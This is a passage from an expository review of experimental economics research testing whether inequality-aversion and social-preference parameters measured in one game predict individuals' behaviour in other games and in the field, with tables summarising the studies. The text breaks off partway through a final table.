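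About a third of the subjects were consistent across four decisions. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half to the public good, and 11 did none of these. If the four decisions had been unrelated, one would expect only seven or eight subjects to fit either pattern. The nine cooperators had a higher β than the other subjects, as the model requires. Their α was if anything higher than average, although it should have been low, because people who dislike having less than others should avoid cooperating first.

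Blanco and colleagues conclude that inequality aversion can stand in for several motives, each of which matters in some games, and that a person can have one of these motives strongly without having the others. They would trust a model calibrated in one type of game only for games in which the same motives dominate. They acknowledge that it is difficult to know beforehand which motives will dominate in a new game, which makes this rule hard to apply. For example, few testers would have guessed that behavior in the prisoner's dilemma would predict ultimatum offers better than behavior in a task designed to measure generosity.

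### How much 61 subjects can show

With 61 subjects, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about two times in three. The correlation of 0.13 between β and ultimatum offers has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.37, so the failure to predict individual offers is consistent with anything from no relationship to a moderate one. It is also uncertain whether β predicts second moves better than it predicts offers or contributions, because chance could produce the difference between correlations of 0.34 and 0.13.

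The small sample also favours the model in the group tests and hurts it in the individual ones. Blanco and colleagues accept the model at the group level unless the data contradict it significantly, but at the individual level they reject it unless it does significantly better than chance. Fewer subjects make significance harder to reach in both cases. The forecast for first moves, for instance, was wrong by nine people out of 61 and still passed the group test. The small sample may therefore explain some of the contrast between good aggregate prediction and poor individual prediction.

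The model's group-level successes also depend on assumptions about players' beliefs. If proposers had known how responders would react, the model predicts that all of them would have offered an even split, but only about half did. Players who knew the true distribution of α and β should have contributed nothing to the public good, yet 44 people contributed. If first movers had known that only 38 percent of second movers would repay cooperation, none should have cooperated except perhaps the nine who accepted even an offer of zero, but 21 did. In aggregate, then, the model can fit three of the four distributions under some assumptions about beliefs.

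Without repeated measurements, nobody can say how much of the weak carry-over comes from noise. But ultimatum offers and contributions were reliable enough to correlate at 0.49 and 0.41 with the second move, so noise in those two decisions cannot alone explain why β predicted them so poorly. Either β was noisy, or it measured something that matters less in those games.

The model would probably have failed even with a more flexible formula. Blanco and colleagues used rank-based tests, and the ranking of subjects would not change if the dislike of inequality grew more than proportionally with the payoff gap. They also point out that Bolton and Ockenfels's theory of inequality aversion has the same implications in these games.

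### Later and parallel tests

Teyssier (2009), in *Inequity and Risk Aversion in Sequential Public Good Games*, tested whether β predicts choices better when a player doesn't have to guess what the other will do. Each of 118 students in Lyon first completed an ultimatum game, a dictator task similar to the one at Royal Holloway, and lottery choices that measured risk aversion. They then played a public-good game in which both players had 10 points and each point contributed gave both players 0.8 points. The first mover could contribute any whole number of points. The second mover could only match the contribution or give nothing, and chose separately for each contribution from 1 to 10. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second mover with a β of at least 0.2 should always match, and one with a lower β should never match.

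The 27 students who always matched had an average β of 0.55, and the 47 who never did had an average of 0.17. The threshold of 0.2 correctly predicts the behavior of about 74 percent of these 74 students, compared with 64 percent for a forecast that nobody matches. This is better than the result at Royal Holloway, but a tester could not have identified these students in advance. The remaining 44 behaved in ways the model rules out. Of these, 22 matched only contributions that were not too high, 16 matched only high ones, and six followed no clear pattern.

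As at Royal Holloway, the model also overpredicted cooperation in the group. Of the 118 students, 67 had a β of at least 0.2, so the model predicted that they would always match, but only 27 students did. In both experiments, then, β helped to identify the more cooperative second movers, but predictions based on it were too high. This fits the wider literature, in which average estimates of β are considerably higher from dictator games than from strategic games.

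As in Blanco and colleagues' experiment, α had no detectable effect on what first movers did in Teyssier's, which was almost twice as large. Students who were more averse to risk contributed less, and those who expected others to contribute a lot contributed more.

The evidence on simultaneous contributions is less consistent. Dannenberg, Riechmann and colleagues (2007), in *Inequity Aversion and Individual Behavior in Public Good Games*, classified subjects with modified ultimatum and dictator games, then paired subjects with particular preferences for two public-good games, one of which allowed punishment. Unlike in the Royal Holloway study, β influenced behavior. The other main influence was information about the partner's type, which may explain the difference between the two studies, since players who know something about their partner have less need to guess how much the partner will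 contribute.

In *Inequity aversion revisited*, Yang, Onderstal and Schram (2016) report stronger individual prediction than earlier studies had found, and the result held when they changed the stakes. Predictive power fell sharply once subjects could reciprocate each other's actions. Yang and colleagues infer that parameters are biased if they come from games that allow reciprocity. The ultimatum game allows it, since a responder who rejects £5 may want to punish the proposer for a stingy offer. This could help to explain why α predicts behaviour in other games poorly. The same bias cannot explain why β only weakly predicts offers and contributions, because β is estimated from a dictator game, where the recipient has done nothing to reward or punish.

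### The dispute over calibration

While Blanco and colleagues were preparing their study, economists were arguing about whether Fehr and Schmidt's success at the group level meant much. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used research on inequality aversion as a case study of a field that needed stricter standards. Much of the argument was about calibration, or how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the shares of people with different values of α and β.

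In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper, 30 percent of people were selfish, 30 percent had α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, 30 percent had α = 1 and β = 0.6, and 10 percent had α = 4 and β = 0.6. In three later papers on experiments with employment contracts, Fehr and various co-authors assumed that 60 percent were selfish and the other 40 percent had α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked objected that the ultimatum data did not uniquely identify the 1999 distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt changed parameters when new data required it.

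Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution consistent with the ultimatum game and had presented their check as a rough one. They denied having adjusted the parameters to fit new results. They said they had reduced the four types to two because four would have made the contract games very tedious to solve, and that they had kept the same two in all three papers.

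Fehr and Schmidt also defended using a model that is wrong about many individuals. In one contract experiment, employers could promise a voluntary bonus for good work. The model forecast an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, and the actual averages were 15.0 and 5.2. Its forecast for the average bonus was less accurate, at 6.2 compared with an actual 10.4. Many employers paid a bonus somewhere between nothing and the amount that would have equalised earnings, and some rewarded the same effort at one time but not at another. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the model predicts this individual behaviour less well, but argue that it still helps to explain why bonus contracts outperformed contracts that relied on a generous wage paid in advance.

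A second reply, *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009), defended inequality aversion as a motive with evidence from other experiments. Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. That is too strong, because Fehr and Schmidt had denied a claim about the parameters, but nobody disputed that the distribution had changed or that the ultimatum data allowed other distributions.

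Binmore and Shaked propose instead that people arrive at the laboratory with various social norms, that the presentation of the game triggers one of them, and that with experience players move towards choices that serve their own interests. In the rejoinder they note that fewer than half of inexperienced players defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but about 90 percent do so after roughly ten trials. If they are right, measurements of people who play each game once may not predict what the same people do with practice. Fehr and Schmidt object that a theory of norms can explain any result after the fact unless it specifies which norm applies when. They add that a decline in cooperation does not prove that people stopped caring about others, because in their model a few selfish players can make everyone stop contributing.

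How much the choice of distribution matters depends on the game. Both of Fehr and Schmidt's distributions give 40 percent of people a β of 0.6 and everyone else a β of 0.25 or less. The threshold in the Royal Holloway prisoner's dilemma is 0.3, so both distributions imply that 40 percent of second movers will repay cooperation. The actual figure was 38 percent, while the β values that Blanco and colleagues had measured in the same people implied 67 percent. In Teyssier's game the threshold is 0.2, so the first distribution implies that 70 percent of second movers will always match, while the second implies that 40 percent will. The actual figure was 23 percent.

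An assumed distribution can thus forecast a group's behavior better than careful measurements of its members, but the forecast from another distribution that looks equally reasonable can differ by 30 percentage points in the next game. In Blanco and colleagues' data, a good average also reveals little about individuals. When they fitted a single α and β to everyone's choices in all four games, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution. Yet the parameters measured for each of the same 61 people had failed to predict that person's offers, contributions and first moves.

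## Human studies in which estimated weights did predict other games

At Royal Holloway, Blanco and colleagues estimated each person's parameters from just two switching points. Bruhin and colleagues collected far more data on each of their subjects, students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices about dividing points with an anonymous partner in each of two sessions, one in February 2010 and one three months later. These were the 39 allocation choices described earlier, the same 39 after a kind move by the partner, and the same 39 after an unkind move. In the second session, the students also played ten trust games and two games in which they could reward or punish another player. Bruhin and colleagues forecast behaviour in these twelve games using the weights from that session's 117 choices.

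### Three preference types in Zurich

The model is Charness and Rabin's, except that a student's weight can also rise after a kind move. A mixture model sorted the 160 students with usable data into three preference types:

| Preference type | Share of students | w when ahead | w when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
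| Behindness averse | about 10% | about 0 | −0.78 |

Kindness raised strong altruists' weight to 1.59 when they were ahead and 0.45 when they were behind, but the other two types showed no reliable response to it.

Bruhin and colleagues chose three types because with two or four, the types' estimated weights changed significantly between February and May. None of the three is selfish, although simulations showed that the method would have detected a selfish type if there had been one. Other studies may find more selfish people partly because they make generosity more expensive. Andreoni and Miller, whose dictator games Fehr and Charness discuss, classified 47 percent of their students as selfish. But raising the other player's payoff by a dollar always cost the students at least 25 cents, so a moderate altruist with a weight of 0.15 would have given nothing in any of those games.

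### Forecasting trust, reward and punishment

In the trust games, the partner could settle for 600 points each or trust the student. A trusted student could keep 1,200 points and leave the partner with nothing, or make the trustworthy choice, which gave the partner 900. The amount the student gave up by being trustworthy rose from 0 to 900 points over the ten games. A moderate altruist with a weight of 0.15 would give up at most 0.15 × 900 = 135 points, and so should be trustworthy when that means giving up 100 points but not 200. A strong altruist should be willing to give up about 600 points, or even all 900 once the response to kindness is included. A behindness-averse student should never be trustworthy.

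In the two remaining games, the other player first chose between a generous and a selfish division. The student could then pay 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower that player's payoff by ten times as much. At this price, anyone with a weight above 0.1 should reward, and anyone with a weight below −0.1 should punish.

The table shows how much of the variance in behaviour the forecasts explained. The background variables, such as age and personality, are ones a tester could collect without a source game.

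| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Background variables only | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Background and forecast from the student's type | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| The same, plus the student's own estimated weights | 37.4% | 30.2% |

In Bruhin and colleagues' study, the three types predicted almost as well as the individual estimates, which use more than 50 times as many parameters. The individual estimates explained no more of the variance than the types did, probably because noise largely averages out within a type but remains in each individual estimate.

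These percentages probably overstate how well the weights distinguish one person from another. A student's age and personality are the same in all ten trust games, so these background variables cannot explain why people become less trustworthy as the cost of being trustworthy rises, whereas the forecasts can because their formula includes the cost. A forecast that gave every student the same average weights would also capture the effect of cost, but Bruhin and colleagues did not use one as a baseline for these games. The weights and the predicted choices also came from the same session, so a passing mood could have affected both.

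Some of the forecast errors are hard to explain as noise. The behindness-averse students were about as trustworthy as the moderate altruists, and both groups often chose the trustworthy option at low and medium costs. Both kinds of altruist punished unkind divisions, although their estimated weights implied that they would never punish. The behindness-averse students did punish the most, but only after an unkind move, whereas the model predicted that they would also punish after kind moves.

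Bruhin and colleagues suspect that the kindness of being trusted, or the unkindness of refusing an equal split, was more obvious in these games than in the allocation choices. If so, the response to kindness that they measured in the allocation choices was smaller than the response in these games. The behindness-averse group was also small and unstable. Only 56.5 percent of the students in the group in May had been there in February.

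### A test on the Danish population

Zurich students may be unusual, and few testers can ask each person 117 questions. In *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) gave a short test online to a broad sample of Danes. The Equality-Equivalence Test consists of 14 choices between 50 kroner for each person and an unequal division. The unequal division gives the other person 25 kroner in seven of the choices and 75 kroner in the remaining seven, while the chooser's own amount varies.

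Suppose someone prefers an equal split of 50 kroner each to 58 for herself and 25 for the other person, but chooses the unequal split when her own amount rises to 70. She was willing to give up 8 kroner to raise the other person's payoff by 25, but not 20, so the weight she puts on the other person's payoff when she is ahead lies between 0.32 and 0.80. Of the 885 people who made these choices, 235 switched back and forth in a way that no stable weight could explain, leaving 650 for the main analysis.

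As second movers in a trust game, these people could keep 90 kroner and leave the first mover with 20, or take 40 and give the first mover 80. Being trustworthy cost them 50 kroner and raised the other's payoff by 60. It also put the second mover behind, which makes it unattractive to anyone averse to inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the second mover should be trustworthy only if 7β − 4α is above 5. Even someone with no envy (α = 0) would need a β above 0.71, which is equivalent to a weight of more than 2.5 when ahead.

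People whose weights predicted the trustworthy choice made it 23 percentage points more often than the others. The forecast was right for 474 of 650 people, or 73 percent, and explained 2.7 percent of the variance in second movers' choices. But judging from the regression results, only about a quarter of second movers were trustworthy, so forecasting betrayal for everyone would have been right about 75 percent of the time. As at Royal Holloway, the weights helped to identify who was more likely to cooperate but did not improve on the simplest yes-or-no forecast.

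The public-good game provides evidence on stability over time because the same people had played it more than a year before the preference test, whereas the trust game was part of the same round of experiments as the test. Each member of a group of four received 50 kroner, and the experimenters doubled the group's contributions and split them equally. Contributors therefore lost half a krone for each krone they put in, and under the model only people with a weight of at least 1 when ahead should contribute. Hedegaard and colleagues had also asked each player what the others would contribute on average, so they could forecast each person's contribution. Actual contributions were about 0.21 kroner higher for each extra krone in the forecast, and the forecast explained 6.4 percent of the variance.

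That forecast combines weights with expectations, and the expectations mattered much more. The two scores from the preference test explained 4.2 percent of the variance in contributions on their own, and adding players' expectations raised this to 59.8 percent. The score for generosity when ahead remained a significant predictor, but its estimated effect fell by half. Expectations may predict contributions partly because people who plan to contribute a lot assume that others will too. The model's forecasts of how much people would contribute were also far off. People the test classified as selfish contributed an average of 31.6 of their 50 kroner, compared with 38.5 for altruists, and only 22 percent of individual forecasts were exactly right.

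Hedegaard and colleagues compared the weights with 21 other variables, including income, education, IQ, personality and political attitudes. The forecast from the weights was the best predictor in both games. All the variables together, including the forecast, explained only 6.6 percent of the variance in trustworthiness and 13.6 percent in contributions. The forecast accounted for 36 percent of the explained variance in trustworthiness and 27 percent in contributions, or roughly 2 and 4 percentage points of the total variance.

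Some of the same Danes had played an ordinary dictator game with 150 kroner. The amount they kept did not predict their trustworthiness or contributions, and it was not even related to their scores on the Equality-Equivalence Test. The game may be too crude a measure, because it consists of a single decision at a single price of giving. Holm and Danielson, whom Hedegaard and colleagues cite, did find that dictator giving was related to behaviour in a trust game, in both Tanzania and Sweden.

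### New choices of the same kind

*The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) reports the most accurate forecasts. Its 1,731 participants broadly represented the French- and German-speaking populations of Switzerland. Each person made 12 choices, each among seven options, with an equal split as the middle option. In some choices, moving away from one's own best option helped the other person, and in others it harmed them.

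Fehr and colleagues first grouped people by the similarity of their raw choices, without assuming a utility function. Three preference types appeared in all four datasets: inequality averse (45 to 54 percent of people), altruistic (30 to 42 percent), and mostly selfish (10 to 24 percent). The researchers then estimated weights for each type and used them to forecast further choices in which a person was either always ahead or always behind. These choices are hard to forecast because someone who wants equality picks the middle option in the original choices but should pick one of the extremes in the new ones.

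| Forecasting method | Exact choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14% |
| Boosted trees | 27.9–33.0% |
| Same weights for everyone | 49–65% |
| Individual weights | 67.9–70.4% |
| Weights of the person's type | 66.5–72.5% |

Boosted trees are a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They reproduced at least 97 percent of the original choices but could not extend the pattern to the new choices. Andrews and colleagues found a similar weakness in flexible algorithms when the lotteries changed. The utility function did better because it contains a rule for trading one's own payoff against someone else's, and that rule applies whatever payoffs the options offer.

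However, the predicted choices were further allocation tasks, not different games. Choosers did not have to anticipate an opponent's move or respond to a kind or unkind act, and the other person could not affect their payoff. The hit rates therefore show that a weight carries over to new prices and degrees of inequality, but not that it carries over to bargaining or cooperation. The row with the same weights for everyone shows how accurate predictions can be without measuring individual differences. Knowing a person's type raised the hit rate by 7 to 18 percentage points.

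The Swiss types also differ from those in Zurich, where no type was inequality-averse or selfish. Students may be less averse to inequality than other people, but the Zurich students also could never choose an equal split, while participants in the later study always could. Bruhin and colleagues mention an ultimatum experiment in which 71 percent of proposers chose 10–10 over keeping 17 and offering 3. When the equal split was replaced with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder, only 33 percent chose that option. A person's preference type may therefore depend partly on which options the test includes.

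### Retest stability

A weight can predict behaviour next year only if it stays stable until then. According to Fehr and Charness, the Zurich students' individual estimates from February and May correlated at 0.48 and 0.56 for the two distributional parameters. The three-year correlations in the Swiss population sample were only a little lower, at 0.43 and 0.46. The two studies differ in task and sample, but the small drop suggests that most of the disagreement between two measurements comes from noise or short-term fluctuation rather than slow changes in people's preferences.

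Preference types seem more stable, partly because there are only three, so many people would keep theirs by chance. In the Swiss panel, 68 percent of people had the same type three years later, and in Zurich 76 percent did after three months. Given how common each type was, about 40 percent would have matched in either study if the second assignment had been random. People in the Swiss panel also faced identical choices both times, and they made the same choice 55 percent of the time.

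Of the people classified as altruistic or inequality averse in 2017, 89 percent were in one of those two types in 2020, only slightly more than the roughly 84 percent of the whole panel who were. The evidence of stability is clearer for the selfish type, since 60 percent of its members were classified as selfish again in 2020, compared with 16 percent of the whole panel. In a German panel of 2,583 people who took the Equality-Equivalence Test twice, two years apart, 60 percent had the same type both times, out of four possible types.

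### Measuring cooperation in strategic games

Other researchers have tested whether cooperative behaviour itself is stable, without estimating weights. According to Hedegaard and colleagues, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that prosocial behaviour was correlated across five games and over 124 days, and called this general tendency a "cooperative phenotype". Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, again found positive correlations between games, among more than 7,000 subjects in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. They also found similar stability over time in the two countries where they could test it. People who cooperated more also trusted strangers more and were more inclined to judge moral dilemmas by rules than by consequences.

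These correlations imply that rankings carry over to some extent. They do not provide a weight for calculating choices in a new game, and they could reflect optimism about other people as easily as concern for them.

The link with rule-based moral judgment fits a motive that allocation tasks cannot distinguish from altruism. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, consider people who ask what they would earn if the other player followed the same strategy as they do. Such people put weight κ on this hypothetical payoff and 1 − κ on their actual payoff. Suppose each of two people has an equal chance of being the dictator, and the experimenter multiplies any gift by m. An altruist gives everything if w is above 1/m, and a person with the Kantian motive does so if κ is above 1/m. Someone with w = 0.5 and someone with κ =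 0.5 therefore make the same choices in every such dictator game.

The altruist and the Kantian would act differently in the Royal Holloway prisoner's dilemma. An altruist with a weight of 0.5 both when ahead and when behind would cooperate even after the first player defected, because giving up £3 would still raise that player's payoff by £7. The person with κ = 0.5 would cooperate first, repay cooperation and answer defection with defection, as long as she expects others to answer defection with defection. A Kantian concern can therefore explain the link between first and second moves at Royal Holloway, which inequality aversion does not easily explain.

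To separate the motives, van Leeuwen and Alger estimated preferences from 18 strategic games: six each of sequential prisoner's dilemmas, small trust games and small ultimatum games. They also asked the subjects what they expected their opponents to do. Most subjects' behaviour was compatible with some Kantian concern. Adding this concern to a model that included attitudes to inequality improved out-of-sample predictions, and its overall value was similar to that of established motives such as reciprocity. In the published article, they describe the subjects as two or three types, all of which combine a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or of both.

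### How the designs differ from the negative studies

The Royal Holloway experiment and the three main studies here differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Subjects analysed | Choices behind each person's weights | What the weights had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | 61 | 21 ultimatum responses, 21 dictator choices | one decision each as proposer, contributor, first mover and second mover |
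| Bruhin and colleagues | 160 | 117 | ten trust decisions, rewards and punishments |
| Hedegaard and colleagues | 650 | 14 | one trust decision, one contribution |
| Fehr and colleagues | 1,731 | 12, with seven options each | further allocation choices |

Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict between the Danish and the Royal Holloway results. In Denmark, people predicted to be trustworthy were trustworthy 23 percentage points more often than the rest. At Royal Holloway, people with a β above the threshold repaid cooperation 26 points more often than those below it. For contributions, the two Danish scores together correlated with behaviour at about 0.2. At Royal Holloway the correlation with β was 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.34, which includes the Danish figure. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study with 61 subjects will find a significant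 result only about one time in three, while a study with 650 will almost always find one. The two sets of estimates are therefore compatible, although Hedegaard and colleagues present their findings as a contrast to those of Blanco and colleagues.

More choices per person should reduce noise. The Zurich study had by far the most, both for estimating the weights and for measuring trustworthiness, and this probably contributed to its better results. It is hard to say how much, because the Zurich figure of 34.9 percent includes the effect of varying the cost of trustworthiness, while the Danish figure of 2.7 percent comes from a single decision at a fixed cost.

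The Zurich source game also closely resembled its destination games. Two thirds of the source choices followed a kind or unkind move by the partner, and a trusted player faces the same kind of decision. Fehr and colleagues predicted choices even closer to their source task, and their forecasts were the most accurate. At Royal Holloway, the dictator task was most accurate in predicting the second move in the prisoner's dilemma, where the player knows what the other has done.

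Apart from the work on Kantian morality, the positive results based on estimated weights include almost no decisions that depend on guessing what someone else will do. The exception is the Danish public-good game, in which the researchers had asked the players for their guesses. The Danes had also made choices as first movers in the trust game, but Hedegaard and colleagues analysed only the second movers, whose decisions are more clearly about dividing money. The Royal Holloway forecasts had failed completely for first moves.

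## Why a weight carries over to some games and not to others

In the human studies, weights estimated from allocation choices predicted further allocation choices well, second moves moderately and first moves not at all. Noise weakens every forecast, but it does not explain why forecasts are so much worse for some games than for others. Five other causes can explain the difference, and they need different remedies.

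### The wrong motive

Ultimatum games with random offers separate a dislike of inequality from a wish to punish the proposer. In the experiment that introduced this design, reported in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995), responders accepted low offers more readily from a random device than from a person.

Suppose Ella, who rejects £5 from a person and accepts £6, would reject only £1 or less from the device. Her estimated α is 0.61 in the game with the person and 1.5/17, or 0.09, in the game with the device. A tester who assumes inequality aversion would conclude that most of her envy disappeared between the games. In Charness and Rabin's model, her preferences are the same in both games: she puts a weight σ of −0.09 on the payoff of someone better off, and this weight falls by a further θ of 0.52 if that person has behaved badly.

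This is why Fehr and Charness call stability across contexts "theory-dependent". A tester who may add a new motive after every failed forecast will never find an unstable preference. Blanco and colleagues accept that choosing between "unstable preferences" and "several specific motives" may be a matter of taste. But a third game can test the added motive. With a β of 0.425, Ella would normally pay up to 74p to give a poorer player a pound. If θ is 0.52, she should pay nothing when that player has just treated her badly, because 0.425 − 0.52 is negative. If she is still generous, reciprocity was the wrong explanation.

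The standard games make it easy to confuse inequality aversion with reciprocity. Charness and Rabin point out that players in these games can usually reduce inequality by destroying money only when they also have a reason to retaliate. They also found that givers mostly made equally large generous sacrifices when nobody had been kind to them. Reciprocity should therefore distort α, the weight on being behind, more than β, the weight on being ahead.

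Adding reciprocity would not correct every forecast. Cooperating first in a prisoner's dilemma is kind, so reciprocal second movers at Royal Holloway should have cooperated more than their β implied, but second movers cooperated much less than that.

### Expectations about other people

First movers and contributors act partly on what they expect others to do, and people tend to expect others to behave as they would themselves. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Blanco and colleagues drop the word "false" because the inference can be rational. A player who knows nothing about the others has at least one example of how people behave, her own choice. If she starts out thinking every cooperation rate equally likely and counts her own choice as one observation, she will expect two thirds of others to repay cooperation if she would repay it herself, and one third if she would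 not.

A first mover's choice can depend on these expectations. In the Royal Holloway prisoner's dilemma, a first mover with an α of 0 should cooperate if she thinks the chance of repayment is above 43 percent. With an α of 0.5, the threshold is 67 percent. Among people with an α between 0 and 0.5, those who would repay cooperation should therefore cooperate first, and those who would not should defect. First and second moves would then be correlated even though these people differ only in how they would respond to cooperation.

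The consensus effect could account for the link between the two moves at Royal Holloway. In a follow-up experiment, Blanco and colleagues asked players what they expected and concluded that this effect was the main reason for the link. The Kantian motive that van Leeuwen and Alger studied may also contribute.

The consensus effect could also explain why the people who rejected low ultimatum offers tended to make higher ones. Someone who would reject £5 will expect others to reject it too. Small differences in expectations could shift offers a lot, because offers between £6 and £9 earned proposers £9.00 to £9.60 on average, while offering half earned £10.

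If a weight fails to carry over because of players' expectations, asking players what they expect should improve the forecast, as it did in the Danish public-good game. A correlation that depends on the consensus effect may also disappear in a new setting, because a player who knows how her partners behave no longer needs to guess from her own behaviour.

### Responsibility and strategic position

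A dictator alone decides the recipient's payoff, whereas an ultimatum proposer faces someone who can refuse the offer. Colin Camerer (2003), whom Blanco and colleagues quote, suspects that this difference changes how much people look after the other player. He proposes that the last player whose move affects someone's payoff is responsible for that person. A player who makes the last move affecting another person's payoff should therefore treat that person fairly, but if people make the last move affecting their own payoff, others can leave them to look after themselves.

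Dictators and second movers in the prisoner's dilemma are both responsible for the other player, and β from the dictator task predicted second moves. It did not predict offers, contributions or first moves, where the player has no such responsibility. Camerer's rule fits these results, but it would not predict the three strongest correlations in the Royal Holloway data, which all link the second move to decisions without that responsibility.

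Fehr and Schmidt later suggested a related distinction when they recommended measuring social preferences in strategic situations, where the recipient of a gift can affect the giver's payoff. This rules out the dictator game.

Blanco and colleagues conclude that a full account of their data would need two guilt parameters, a distributional β measured by the dictator task and a reciprocal β measured by the second move after cooperation. The reciprocal β would explain why the second move predicted offers and contributions so well. However, the two parameters overlap, since the dictator task also predicted second moves. The distinction also doesn't explain the results for α, which came from a strategic game but failed to predict contributions and first moves. A tester who adopts two guilt parameters needs an extra source task and has to decide which parameter applies in the destination game.

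### Options, names and norms

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List found that about 70 percent of dictators gave something in the basic version, where they could only give. When they could also take a dollar from the recipient, about 35 percent gave.

No values of α and β can explain this drop. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone generous enough to give money when ahead would dislike taking more, because that would put her even further ahead. The new option should therefore have affected only people who already gave nothing. A more plausible explanation is that the available options change what an act means. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the basic game but a fairly decent one when taking is possible. Nicholas Bardsley's *Dictator Game Giving* (2008) also added taking options. Blanco and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people see games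 with and without taking as fundamentally different problems.

The name of a game can matter as much as its options. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one third in the "Wall Street Game". People who knew the students had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. They also expected the name to matter much less than it did.

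The game's name may have changed the students' preferences, or it may have changed only what they expected of each other. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may expect the other player to defect. If only expectations changed, the name should have less influence on a second mover who has seen the first move. Either way, a tester who estimates a weight under one name and applies it under the other could mispredict a third of the group.

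### Payoffs outside the tested range

A tester may identify the right motive but use the wrong formula for it. The dictator task at Royal Holloway measured how much people disliked being £20 ahead, but a second mover who defects after cooperation is only £10 ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's linear model assumes that the dislike is half as large at half the gap. If it instead grows with the square of the gap, it is only a quarter as large, and the linear model's estimate is twice what it should be.

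Ella gave up £8.50 to avoid being £20 ahead. Under the squared formula, being £10 ahead lowers her utility by £2.13 instead of £4.25. Defecting is then worth 17 − 2.13 = 14.87 to her, more than the 14 she gets from cooperating, so the forecast changes to defection. In general, the squared formula predicts cooperation only from people whose measured β is above 0.6. Blanco and colleagues report that 43 percent of their subjects switched to the equal split at £9 or less, which means a β of at least 0.575. The formula therefore predicts at most 26 cooperators, which is much closer to the actual 23 than the straight-line model's 41.

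This calculation shows how a wrong formula can make the group forecast inaccurate without changing the ranking of subjects. It does not prove that the squared formula is right, since people may simply be less generous in strategic games.

Some source games cannot reveal certain preferences. Many studies offer only choices in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and fit a formula that cannot represent envy. According to Fehr and Charness, Andreoni and Miller also gave 34 of their students the chance to lower both payoffs and so reduce the other player's lead. Eight did so, which the usual choices alone would not have shown.

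Risk causes a similar problem. Fehr and Charness describe a dictator game with a prize that the players cannot divide, so the dictator can share only by giving the recipient some chance of winning it. One player always ends up with everything, so Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that nobody with a β below 1 will share, yet many dictators do.

Saito (2013) proposed a model in which people put a weight δ on equality of expected payoffs and 1 − δ on equality of final payoffs. For example, someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would divide a sum of money equally, but would share chances of winning a prize only if δ were above 0.875. Fehr and Charness know of no study that has estimated δ together with the other parameters. In experiments by Brock, Lange and Ozbay, dictators gave less when the recipient got a chance of a prize instead of cash, but giving in the ordinary game still strongly predicted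 who would equalise expected payoffs under risk.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

All of these causes can operate at once when a tester uses a laboratory game to predict everyday behaviour. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) tested such predictions with a new experiment and a review of earlier studies. Their 2015 working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, describes the experiment, in which 363 people came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week.

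On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven one-shot games: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public-good game. On the third day, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, each person met a research assistant who asked for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

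In LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, people behaved fairly consistently across the games, and about two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant. But those decisions barely predicted what people did outside the games. Only one of the 40 correlations between games and field behaviour was significant, when chance alone would produce about two, and none remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The games predicted self-reported past behaviour little better, with no correlation above 0.2.

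Each of these tests had little statistical power, because only 44 to 73 people faced each field situation and only half of them made some of the game decisions. If every true correlation had been 0.14, about five of the 40 tests would have been significant on average. Finding only one significant result is therefore consistent with no relationship or a very weak one, but unlikely if the relationship is strong.

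*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation of 0.14 comes from Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's review of earlier studies. In those studies, 39.7 percent of the correlations were significant. Even this may be too favourable, since researchers are more likely to write up and publish positive results.

A single act may be a poor measure of generosity, since a person might refuse to carry a box only because she is late for a train. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tracked people's daily prosocial behaviour for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions became much better as the researchers averaged over more acts and more rounds. A tester can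 therefore use games to learn something about how helpful a person generally is, even if the person's next act remains hard to predict.

Another reply is that the games were too unlike the situations they were used to predict. In *Bridging the gap*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez asked 392 people crossing a university square for a charitable donation. A few days earlier, most had played one of four versions of a dictator game, each more like the request in the square than the last. The same people later received an email about volunteering.

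| Dictator game | Correlation with donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with another participant as recipient | 0.21 | 0.16 |
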